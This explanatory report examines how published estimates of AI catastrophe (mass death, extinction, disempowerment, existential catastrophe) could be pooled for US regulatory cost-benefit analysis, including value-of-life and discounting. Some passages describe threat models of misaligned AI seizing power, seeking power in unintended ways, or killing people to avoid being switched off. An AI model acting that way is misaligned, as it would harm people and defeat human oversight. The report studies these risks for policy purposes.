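# Defining the catastrophic outcome when AI risk estimates are pooled for cost-benefit analysis

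## What a regulatory analysis needs from a risk estimate

Researchers, forecasters and AI developers have published many estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, but they don't all mean the same outcome. Some estimates are for human extinction, while others are for a permanent loss of human control, the death of a tenth of humanity, a million deaths, or a loss above some dollar amount. A US agency that wanted to regulate AI might try to pool these estimates, or combine them into one, and compare the result with the cost of a rule. To do that, it needs an endpoint, meaning a single outcome to which both the probability and the dollar value refer. The choice of endpoint depends on how the agency has to use the pooled estimate, which federal practice specifies fairly clearly.

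### The analysis and who reviews it

A regulatory impact analysis is an agency's account of the expected costs and benefits of a major rule. Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* traces the duty to assess them to President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, oversees the process, and its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the drafts. "Economically significant" rules get the fullest analysis. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) defines these as actions that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or would materially harm a sector of the economy, jobs, public health or safety, among other things. A rule that bound the largest AI developers could easily qualify on its costs alone.

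Until 2025, the historically independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, were exempt from this review. President Trump ended the exemption that February with Executive Order 14215, and two months later OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) gave those agencies their first instructions for complying. As a result, it now matters less which agency would write an AI rule.

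The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a typical analysis in October 2026, on a proposal to revise emission standards for oil and gas sites. *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026) sets a baseline (the world without the change), profiles the industry and models compliance costs. It then estimates how emissions would change, how that would affect ozone in the air, and how the ozone would affect health. A final chapter compares costs with benefits and discusses the provisions that the staff did not quantify. A table in the summary gives the monetized result in millions of 2024 dollars for 2027 to 2050, discounted to 2025. An estimate of AI risk would have to fit into a table like that one.

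An agency that skips cost-benefit analysis risks losing in court. In *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, Graham and Noe (2026) argue that judges now expect agencies to weigh costs against benefits unless a statute forbids it. They cite *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that "No regulation is 'appropriate' if it does significantly more harm than good," and *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. They also cite a 2026 decision by a federal court in Texas, which threw out a Federal Trade Commission rule on merger filings partly because the commission had not adequately shown that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs. Graham and Noe both worked at OIRA under George W. Bush and concede that they may be biased. It is uncertain whether courts will go as far as they predict,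 but judges have already struck down several rules on these grounds.

### Which Circular A-4 is in force

OMB's instructions for writing regulatory analyses are in Circular A-4. There are two versions, and the older one is now in force.

OMB issued the first version of Circular A-4 on September 17, 2003. It replaced that version on November 9, 2023, with a revision announced in the *Federal Register* a few days later (OMB 2023). In Executive Order 14192, President Trump told the director of OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one (Federal Register 2025). The director did so on February 12, 2025, in memorandum M-25-15, though some writers date the change to January, when the president signed the order. The 2003 version appears to have remained in force in 2026, since OMB's online list of memoranda, which runs to late June of that year, has no later entry on the circular.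 *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes 2026) also describes a return to the 2003 version. Cordes, who was one of OMB's peer reviewers for the revision, thinks the old text still gives useful guidance but could have been improved.

The first of two differences between the versions that bear on AI is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analyst marks down benefits that arrive later. Cordes reports that the 2003 default is 7 percent, with lower rates such as 3 percent defensible in some cases. OMB proposed 1.7 percent in its 2023 draft and settled on 2 percent in the final text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

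The 2003 and 2023 texts also differ on whose losses count. In 2023 OMB recommended a global point of view. Under the 2003 text, an analysis should focus on US citizens and residents, and an agency reports effects beyond the borders separately. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so if an AI catastrophe killed people at the same rate everywhere, about 96 percent of the deaths would fall outside the main tally. Cordes suggests a middle course in which an agency could show a range of values for the global effects alongside the domestic ones, because Americans would probably pay something to spare foreigners harm, though less than a dollar for each dollar of benefit.

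### The value of a statistical life

When a rule prevents deaths, agencies price the benefit with the value of a statistical life (VSL). The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* defines the VSL as the extra cost that people would willingly bear for safety improvements that together reduce the expected number of deaths by one. The VSL puts a price on small reductions in risk rather than on a particular person's life, and the department notes that the name has often misled both the public and officials.

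Suppose a rule would cut the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, and each person is willing to pay at most $142 for that cut. The rule would prevent one death on average, though no one can know whose. Together the group would pay at most 100,000 × $142, or $14.2 million, which is the value of a statistical life (VSL). Dividing one person's payment by one person's cut in risk ($142 ÷ 0.00001) gives the same answer.

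The $14.2 million figure is the Department of Transportation's current value of a statistical life (VSL) for analyses with a base year of 2025. It comes from the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updated in March 2026. The department's agencies use the figure routinely. For example, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucks and buses, includes the department's VSL in the crash costs it uses to judge its rules, as its *Crash Costs Methodology 2025 Update* (2026) explains.

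In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a death at what the victim would have earned. Economists came to regard this as too low, since people do not value their families and friends mainly for their pay. Economists turned instead to willingness to pay, which they measure in two ways.

The first is to watch what people do, mostly by studying wages. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,420 more, workers who are just willing to take the riskier job are trading money against risk at a rate of $14.2 million per expected death. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists have to separate the premium for danger from the premium for everything else, and assume that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are. The data have improved. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now keeps a complete census of fatal injuries at work,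 and some studies follow the same workers from one job to another, so that differences in taste between people do not distort the comparison. Economists have also studied purchases of bicycle helmets, smoke detectors and safer cars, but the price of a helmet is a poor guide to what the buyer would have paid for the safety.

The second way is to ask people in a survey what they would pay. The economist can describe the risk exactly and offer any choice, including choices for which no market exists. This is useful for AI, since nobody earns a wage premium for exposure to a global catastrophe. But the answers are hypothetical, and the sums people offer often fail to rise in proportion to the risk.

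The Department of Transportation bases its value of a statistical life on wage studies. For its 2013 guidance, it convened five economists, who all agreed that it should use only wage studies from the previous ten years that drew on the census of fatal injuries and applied sound statistical methods. The department found 15 candidates and kept nine, whose estimates averaged $9.14 million in 2012 dollars. It still relies on those nine studies and has adjusted the number for inflation and growth in real incomes, raising it from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million in 2025.

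The department's average depends on its judgment about which studies to include. Two of the studies that it left out had estimates of $21.65 million and $36.17 million, which it considered implausibly high. It may well have been right, but including them would have raised the simple average from about $9.1 million to about $12.7 million. Other agencies also don't have to follow the department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, OMB noted in the 2003 Circular that academic studies had found values from $1 million to $10 million, but it did not recommend a particular value.

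Department of Transportation analysts apply one VSL to everybody, regardless of age, income or the nature of the risk. They also assume that willingness to pay is proportional to the size of the risk removed, so someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 would pay $5,000 to remove a risk five times as large. The department warns that this assumption fails once the payment becomes a large part of a year's income, a limit that matters for catastrophes.

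### From a probability to a dollar benefit

All of this reduces to one formula:

**benefit = population × cut in the average person's probability of death × VSL**

*Population* is the number of people whose deaths the analysis counts. Under the 2003 Circular, the population for the main estimate is the roughly 340 million residents of the United States.

The *cut in the average person's probability of death* is that probability without the rule minus the probability with it. The average covers people whose individual risks may differ. Multiplying the cut by the population gives the expected number of deaths the rule prevents.

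The value of a statistical life (VSL) converts expected deaths into dollars. A rule that lowered the average American's chance of death by 1 in 100,000 would prevent 3,400 deaths in expectation. At a VSL of $14.2 million, the benefit would be about $48 billion.

The middle term is a change in risk, and even a perfect estimate of the danger from AI gives only the starting level. If AI gave the average person a 1 percent chance of death and a rule removed a hundredth of that danger, the reduction would be 1 in 10,000. An agency would need evidence for both the 1 percent and the hundredth, which are separate claims.

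Discounting also affects the value of preventing deaths, and over long periods it can outweigh every other factor. At 7 percent a year, and with the VSL held constant, preventing a death ten years from now is worth about $7.2 million today. Preventing one 75 years from now is worth about $89,000, or about $1.5 million at 3 percent. The analyst therefore needs to know when the deaths would occur, which an estimate of the risk "by 2100" does not specify. From here on, probabilities are cumulative over each estimate's own period, so a 5 percent chance by 2100 means 5 percent over the whole period, not 5 percent a year.

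The probability and the harm in the formula must also refer to the same endpoint. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an event that kills a tenth of all people. An average person's chance of dying in it is 10 percent × 10 percent, or 1 percent, which means 10,000 expected deaths in a city of a million. An analyst who saw "10 percent chance of AI catastrophe" and put 10 percent straight into the formula would get 100,000 expected deaths. At $14.2 million each, this mistake would raise the value of eliminating the risk from $142 billion to $1.42 trillion. (Even the smaller sum comes to $142,000 a person, more than most American households earn in a year, so a constant VSL is already doubtful at this scale.) An analyst could just as easily make the opposite mistake, combining a forecaster's probability of human extinction with the death toll of a lesser disaster and getting a value that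 is far too low.

Regulators' risk estimates usually begin as counts of the outcome they want to price. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, for example, starts from police-reported crashes and a national record of fatal ones. No agency has a comparable estimate for AI, with a probability of death for the average person and a credible figure for how much a rule would lower it. The existing estimates are mostly people's answers to questions about different events. A probability of extinction converts readily into a probability of death, since everyone dies. If the event is the death of "more than 10 percent" of people, the analyst still has to work out how many more. A probability that humanity loses control of its future doesn't include a death toll.

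## What existing AI risk estimates count as a catastrophe

Many AI researchers express the danger as a "p(doom)", a single probability that AI ends in disaster. The term has no agreed definition. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use it to mean human extinction, and others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Elon Musk has put his p(doom) at around 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome. An agency couldn't assign a harm to either number without asking what outcome Musk or Amodei had in mind.

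Other estimates come with a description of the event, sometimes only a few words long. Most concern one of four outcomes: deaths above some threshold, human extinction, either extinction or disempowerment, and existential catastrophe, a broader term for the loss of humanity's future.

### Mass death

The newest forecasts of mass death come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The institute questions AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. The panel's ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains, it covered a global catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, counting only people who were already alive when the five years began. With a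 little over 8 billion people in the world, that means more than 800 million deaths. (The same wave also covered much smaller events, with a threshold in deaths or dollars.)

The institute asked experts to answer separately for two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. The corresponding figures were 1 and 5 percent by 2050, and 0.08 and 1 percent by 2030.

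An analyst who wants one overall probability also needs to know how likely each future is. The Forecasting Research Institute published figures on this in *Introducing LEAP* when it launched the panel, but it revised the post after readers objected to its interpretation of them. The survey had asked people to predict how others would later judge the pace of progress, not to estimate how likely rapid progress was.

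It's also unclear how closely AI has to be involved in the deaths. The institute describes the catastrophe as "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in another. If a terrorist group used an AI model to help design a virus, or two nuclear powers went to war over a shipment of chips, the deaths would be related to AI, but a forecaster could reasonably deny that AI directly caused them. Some panel members thought AI was becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others thought the dangers unrelated to AI were substantial. On the rapid path, the median expert gave 15 percent for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. On the slow path, the share attributed to AI was roughly 30 percent.

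This endpoint counts only deaths, so a permanent dictatorship that killed few people wouldn't qualify. The institute asked about democratic backsliding in a separate question. The threshold also excludes a pandemic that killed 500 million people and a disaster that killed every resident of the United States and nobody else. The second exclusion is a problem for an agency that has to count mainly American deaths. Some panel members doubted that a catastrophe would reach 10 percent because they expected earlier warning events to prompt protective rules. They may well expect serious disasters below the threshold, but this question didn't measure that.

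FRI used the same threshold in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October that year, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons. Thirty AI experts and 88 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median estimate for 2100 was 12 percent among the AI experts and 2.13 percent among the superforecasters. The corresponding medians were 5 and 0.73 percent by 2050, and 0.35 and 0.01 percent by 2030.

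The 2022 experts gave 12 percent, while the 2026 panel gave 10 percent even for rapid progress. The institute asked different people each time, and the 2022 question didn't specify a pace of progress, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

Scott Alexander points out in *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the five-year window would miss mass death spread over decades. For example, if AI gradually displaced people from farmland and energy supplies, billions could die early without enough deaths in any five-year period to count as a catastrophe.

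FRI couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on the longer-range questions it rewarded participants for correctly predicting other participants' answers. Those who did this well tended to give lower risk estimates. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 3 percent for the 10 percent threshold by 2100. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters did better mainly at predicting other superforecasters, whom they may know well.

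Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, so their record does not show which group to believe. Those questions were short-range, and skill at them may not carry over to forecasts for 2100.

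Other surveys have defined a catastrophe by a number of deaths instead of a share of the population. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Hadshar reports that they found a 5 percent chance that "superintelligent AI" would kill a billion people by 2100. A billion people was about 15 percent of humanity in 2008 and is about 12 percent now, so the threshold is close to FRI's, but it has no five-year window. The result for extinction was also 5 percent. Taken literally, this means any AI that killed a billion people would kill everyone. It seems more likely that respondents gave round numbers because the probabilities were very uncertain.

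Metaculus, a public forecasting site, measures catastrophe by a fall in the human population. Hadshar reports its forecast of a 3.99 percent chance that an AI failure would reduce the population by more than 10 percent by 2100. Births replace some of the people who die, so a 10 percent fall in population requires more deaths than the tournament's threshold does.

### Human extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament asked how likely AI was to "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". The median AI expert gave a probability of 0.02 percent by 2030, 1.1 percent by 2050 and 3 percent by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.0001, 0.03 and 0.38 percent for the same dates. Including cases with a few thousand survivors makes almost no difference to a count of deaths, but it matters much more when assessing whether humanity could recover.

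Both groups thought extinction was much less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity, and the teams' written arguments help explain why. Skeptics stressed how hard it would be to find the last survivors. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes that don't depend on the rest of civilization. An AI system trying to stop people from switching it off would have little reason to hunt down a remote village. Other participants replied that an advanced system might invent weapons nobody has thought of, or might kill everyone as a side effect, for example by lowering the oxygen in the atmosphere to keep metal from corroding.

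Much of this dispute is about whether a catastrophe has to kill the last tiny fraction of the population. A forecaster who expected AI to kill 99.9 percent of people, leaving about 8 million alive, should give extinction a probability near zero. An analyst who used only that extinction forecast would leave out more than 8 billion expected deaths.

The forecasts also depend on whether people expect advanced AI to arrive. In a follow-up survey, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labor or change the world as much as doing so would, would exist by 2070. The median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2 percent to 6 percent among the experts. Part of the difference between published estimates therefore comes from disagreement about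 when such systems will exist, rather than about what they would do.

The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) uses the same survivor threshold. In October 2025, its forecast stood at 2 percent, from 76 people. An older Metaculus forecast, which Hadshar gives as 1.9 percent by 2100, is for a population fall of more than 95 percent. That could leave 400 million people alive, so it isn't really a forecast of extinction, although Hadshar lists it with the others.

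The estimate that drew the most public attention in 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) In September, after a colleague resigned over the danger from AI, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The tournament's AI experts had given 1.1 percent for AI-caused extinction by 2050, a later date. AI had advanced a great deal in the four years between the two estimates, but Hubinger's is one person's judgment, given in a social media post rather than in answer to a carefully defined question.

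Other prominent researchers have given similar numbers without a date, which an analyst needs to discount the deaths to present value. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes extinction, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10 percent in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hinton has said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

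Extinction also includes something that a death count leaves out, which is the loss of everyone who would have been born later.

### Extinction or disempowerment

Some surveys combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, a lasting loss of human control over humanity's future. People might survive this, and even live comfortably. It could happen through an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, or gradually, as people hand over decisions to machines until they can no longer take them back.

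The largest such survey is the one that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe. In the fall of 2023 the research group AI Impacts got answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those it contacted. Its questions concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each participant saw one of three versions:

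- The cause was "future AI advances", with no time limit. The median of 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent.
- The cause was again future AI advances, but within the next 100 years. The median of 655 answers was 5 percent and the mean 14.4 percent.
- The cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", with no time limit. The median of 661 answers was 10 percent and the mean 19.4 percent.

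A failure of control is only one way in which AI advances could lead to disaster, so it can't be more likely than disaster from AI advances overall. Its higher median presumably reflects the wording of the question or the different people who answered it. The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

AI Impacts also asked nearly all respondents how good or bad machines that outperform people at every task would be for humanity in the long run. The worst category, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 9 percent. Extinction is only an example in that wording, so respondents could also have counted mass suffering or a lasting tyranny. Grace and colleagues think most respondents had extinction or disempowerment in mind, because the answers were close to those for the more specific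 questions.

None of these answers shows how much of the probability is for extinction. Suppose one researcher gives extinction 9 percent and survivable disempowerment 1 percent, while another gives the reverse. Both would answer 10 percent, although the first expects about nine times as many deaths. The combined endpoint also excludes disasters that leave the survivors in charge, which could include an AI-designed virus that kills half of humanity.

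The 2023 survey is becoming dated because the field has changed so much. AI Impacts reported in its *FAQ* that it had run another round in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". Some computer scientists also object to the survey's questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports Thomas Dietterich's criticism of how they were framed.

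Other groups have answered similar questions very differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who came to a talk at Harvard, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts one. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and the organizers had added the condition that AI development continues unimpeded, so the result is weak evidence of what experts or the public think.

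In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential security asked the AI safety leaders attending for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers shared, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. These estimates probably skew high, because people who think the danger is small rarely work on it or get invited to such a summit. The question also doesn't mention AI, so in principle it covers nuclear war and pandemics, though many respondents probably had AI mainly in mind.

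The attendees' comments show that they understood disempowerment differently. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today were gone. Another put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. A third wondered how much control most people have over their lives even now. An agency that used the 25 percent as a probability of death would misread at least some of these people.

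Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, distinguishes loss of control from death. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Axios adds that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without better alignment, and that in that case "most people could die". An analyst would need separate probabilities for the loss of control and for the deaths that might follow, but Christiano gives neither in these statements.

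### Existential catastrophe

Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk in a 2002 article, as the risk of an outcome that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". This includes extinction, a permanent collapse of civilization, and a dystopia that humanity can never escape.

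Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at 10 percent. His estimate includes outcomes in which no one dies early, such as a stable world government, run by AI or with its help, that permanently closes off better futures. It excludes catastrophes from which humanity recovers, however many people die. A war started by AI that killed 4 billion people would not count if the survivors rebuilt over the next few centuries. Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life from Earth, so if AI systems killed everyone and went on to build a flourishing civilization of their own, that arguably wouldn't count either.

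Estimates that share a definition can still differ widely. Hadshar also lists Fodor's estimate of 0.0005 percent for the same outcome over the same century, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a long report on the subject in 2021, broke the problem into steps. His estimates, each assuming that the earlier steps had happened, were:

- By 2070, developers will be able to build advanced AI systems that plan and act strategically, and will be able to afford it (65 percent).
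- They will have strong incentives to build and use them (80 percent).
- It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 percent).
- Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion (65 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or about 14 percent. Carlsmith then also required that the AI systems go on to permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and that this be an existential catastrophe. These two conditions lowered his estimate to about 5 percent by 2070. He later raised it to over 10 percent.

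The 14 percent and the 5 percent are for very different events. Hadshar groups the 14 percent in a table with the forecasts of more than 10 percent of humanity dying, and gives Carlsmith's definition in a footnote. But AI could do the $1 trillion of damage in that definition without killing anyone. At the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per statistical life, $1 trillion equals about 70,000 deaths, far fewer than the 800 million that the tournament's threshold requires. The 5 percent and Ord's estimate are for events that don't require any particular number of deaths.

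FRI later tried to define existential catastrophe precisely enough to forecast, in a project that brought together people worried about AI and skeptics. The definition covered extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant that, for at least a million years starting before 2100, either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, about 1 percent of its 2022 size, or the population stayed below one million. The institute had wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition but couldn't find a satisfactory test for a permanent dystopia or for the loss of humanity's potential.

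*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports median estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 from 22 people: 20 percent in the worried group and 0.12 percent in the skeptical one. Most outcomes that meet the paper's definition would involve enormous numbers of deaths, which makes it easier to use in a regulatory analysis than Ord's. However, it excludes an AI takeover in which billions of people live on and the economy keeps growing.

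### The estimates compared

The figures for groups are medians, with two exceptions. The Metaculus forecast is the site's combined figure, and Hadshar gives 5 percent for the 2008 survey without saying whether it is a median.

| Who gave the estimate | Event | Cause | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | "AI-related" or "directly caused by AI" | By 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
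| 2022 tournament, in Hadshar | More than 10% of people die within five years | AI | By 2100 | 12% (30 AI experts), 2.13% (88 superforecasters) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, 2008 | A billion deaths | Superintelligent AI | By 2100 | 5% |
| 2022 tournament, in Hadshar | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | AI | By 2100 | 3% (29 AI experts), 0.38% (88 superforecasters) |
| 76 Metaculus users, question by lbiii | Fewer than 5,000 people | AI | Before 2100 | 2% |
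| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | AI | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Future AI advances | No limit, or 100 years | 5% for each |
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Inability to control AI | No limit | 10% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None stated | Before 2100 | 25% |
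| Ord, 2020 | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential | Unaligned AI | About 100 years | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe through disempowerment | Power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| 22 people in the adversarial collaboration | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | AI | By 2100 | 20% (worried), 0.12% (skeptical) |

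## Why estimates of different outcomes cannot simply be averaged

The tournament's AI experts gave 12 percent for the death of more than a tenth of humanity and 3 percent for extinction. The AI researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues gave 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment, and the AI safety leaders at the 2026 summit gave 25 percent for extinction or disempowerment from any cause. The mean of these four estimates is 11.25 percent, but it isn't the probability of any defined outcome, so an analyst can't attach a number of deaths to it.

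The average also depends on how many questions people answer. The same experts in the tournament gave both the 12 percent and the 3 percent estimates, so the two figures do not reflect a disagreement that averaging could resolve. Their mean is 7.5 percent. If the organizers had also asked about the death of half of humanity, and the experts had answered 6 percent, the mean would have dropped to 7 percent without anyone changing their mind.

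### How the outcomes overlap

Suppose one forecaster answers every question, for the same period and with AI as the cause each time. Two inequalities have to hold:

- P(extinction) ≤ P(more than 10% of people die within five years)
- P(extinction) ≤ P(extinction or disempowerment)

The first claim holds even if extinction is slow, for instance because births collapse. Everyone alive at the start of humanity's last five years dies by the end of them, which meets the 10 percent threshold. The second claim is true by definition.

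Mass death can occur without "extinction or disempowerment", since the survivors may stay in charge, and disempowerment can occur without mass death, since people may survive a loss of control. A forecaster can therefore coherently give either outcome the higher probability.

These relations also limit the chance that at least one of the outcomes happens. Suppose the forecaster gives 12 percent to mass death, 5 percent to extinction or disempowerment, and 3 percent to extinction. The first two outcomes overlap by at least 3 percentage points, since extinction belongs to both, and by at most 5. The chance of at least one is 12 + 5 minus the overlap, so it lies between 12 and 14 percent. The mean of the three answers is 6.7 percent, little more than half the lowest possible value.

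One estimate can be subtracted from another if both come from the same person. A forecaster who gives 5 percent to extinction or disempowerment and 3 percent to extinction must give 2 percent to disempowerment that humanity survives. Subtracting estimates from different sources can produce nonsense. Hubinger's figure for extinction is over 10 percent, and the AI researchers' figure for extinction or disempowerment is 5 percent, so subtracting the first from the second would give survivable disempowerment a negative probability.

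Similar inequalities apply to dates, causes and thresholds. A catastrophe by 2050 can't be more likely than the same catastrophe by 2100, and a catastrophe from AI can't be more likely than one from any cause. The death of more than 800 million people can't be more likely than the death of more than a million. An agency can use these rules to check a set of estimates before pooling them.

### When the answers break the rules

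In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent when the cause was any future AI advance and 10 percent when it was specifically a failure to control AI. These medians are inconsistent because the first question includes every case covered by the second.

Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the difference in respondents doesn't seem to fully explain the gap between the answers. The medians were also 5 and 10 percent in the 2022 round, when about 150 people answered each question. In 2023 the gap between the two means was about 2.7 times its standard error, and chance differences between random groups would rarely produce one so large.

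The wording probably influenced the answers. People can judge a specific story to be more likely than the general category that includes it because the story is easier to picture, a mistake psychologists have found in many other settings. Some respondents may also have taken the question about control to mean "How likely is extinction if humans can't control advanced AI?" That probability could reasonably be higher.

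Because respondents tended to answer in round numbers, the medians exaggerated the difference. Across the three versions of the question, the share of respondents who answered 10 percent or more varied only from 41 to 51 percent. Once that share passes half, the median jumps from 5 to 10 percent, so a modest shift in opinion looks like a doubling of the risk.

Framing can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower numbers if they first saw the odds of other rare events. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey, complained to Scientific American that the questions didn't specify a mechanism for extinction. Without one, each respondent has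 to supply their own.

Researchers can catch some of these errors by asking the same people related questions and checking that the answers are consistent. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its adversarial collaboration between 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. For example, if a forecaster gives some earlier event a 10 percent chance and says it would make catastrophe 50 percent likely, their overall probability of catastrophe must be at least 5 percent. The researchers sent incoherent answers back for revision and eventually dropped only 13 of 647 sets of answers, six because they were still incoherent and seven because they implied a probability of exactly 0 or 100 percent. This check makes a person's answers consistent, but they could still all be wrong.

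### Changing the outcome and changing the date

The same project helps show how much of the disagreement about AI risk depends on which outcome is being forecast. Its main question was about existential catastrophe by 2100, defined narrowly as extinction or unrecoverable collapse. One skeptic worked out that the economic threshold for a collapse meant at least about 85 percent of humanity would have to die, and lowered their forecast from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

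The two groups ended about 20 percentage points apart on that question. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, or very low well-being. For the last of these, people in the median country would have to rate their lives below 4 out of 10. (The median country in 2020–2022 was Bolivia, at about 5.7.) Rosenberg and colleagues report these medians:

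| Outcome | Period | Worried group | Skeptical group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Any of the broader outcomes | Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of the broader outcomes | 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of the broader outcomes | 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any of the broader outcomes | Next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The near agreement in the last row comes from changing both the outcome and the date. Between the first two rows, only the outcome changes. The worried group's probability goes from about 170 times the skeptics' to less than 5 times, so the change of outcome accounts for most of the convergence in relative terms. But the gap in percentage points grows from about 20 to about 27, and the longer period then reduces it to 10.

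For a regulatory analysis, the gap in percentage points matters more, because the benefit of removing a risk is proportional to its probability. A broader endpoint therefore wouldn't settle the argument for an agency concerned with this century. The longer period wouldn't help much either, because the skeptics put most of their probability after 2100, and at a 7 percent discount rate, preventing a death in 2200 is worth about $110 today.

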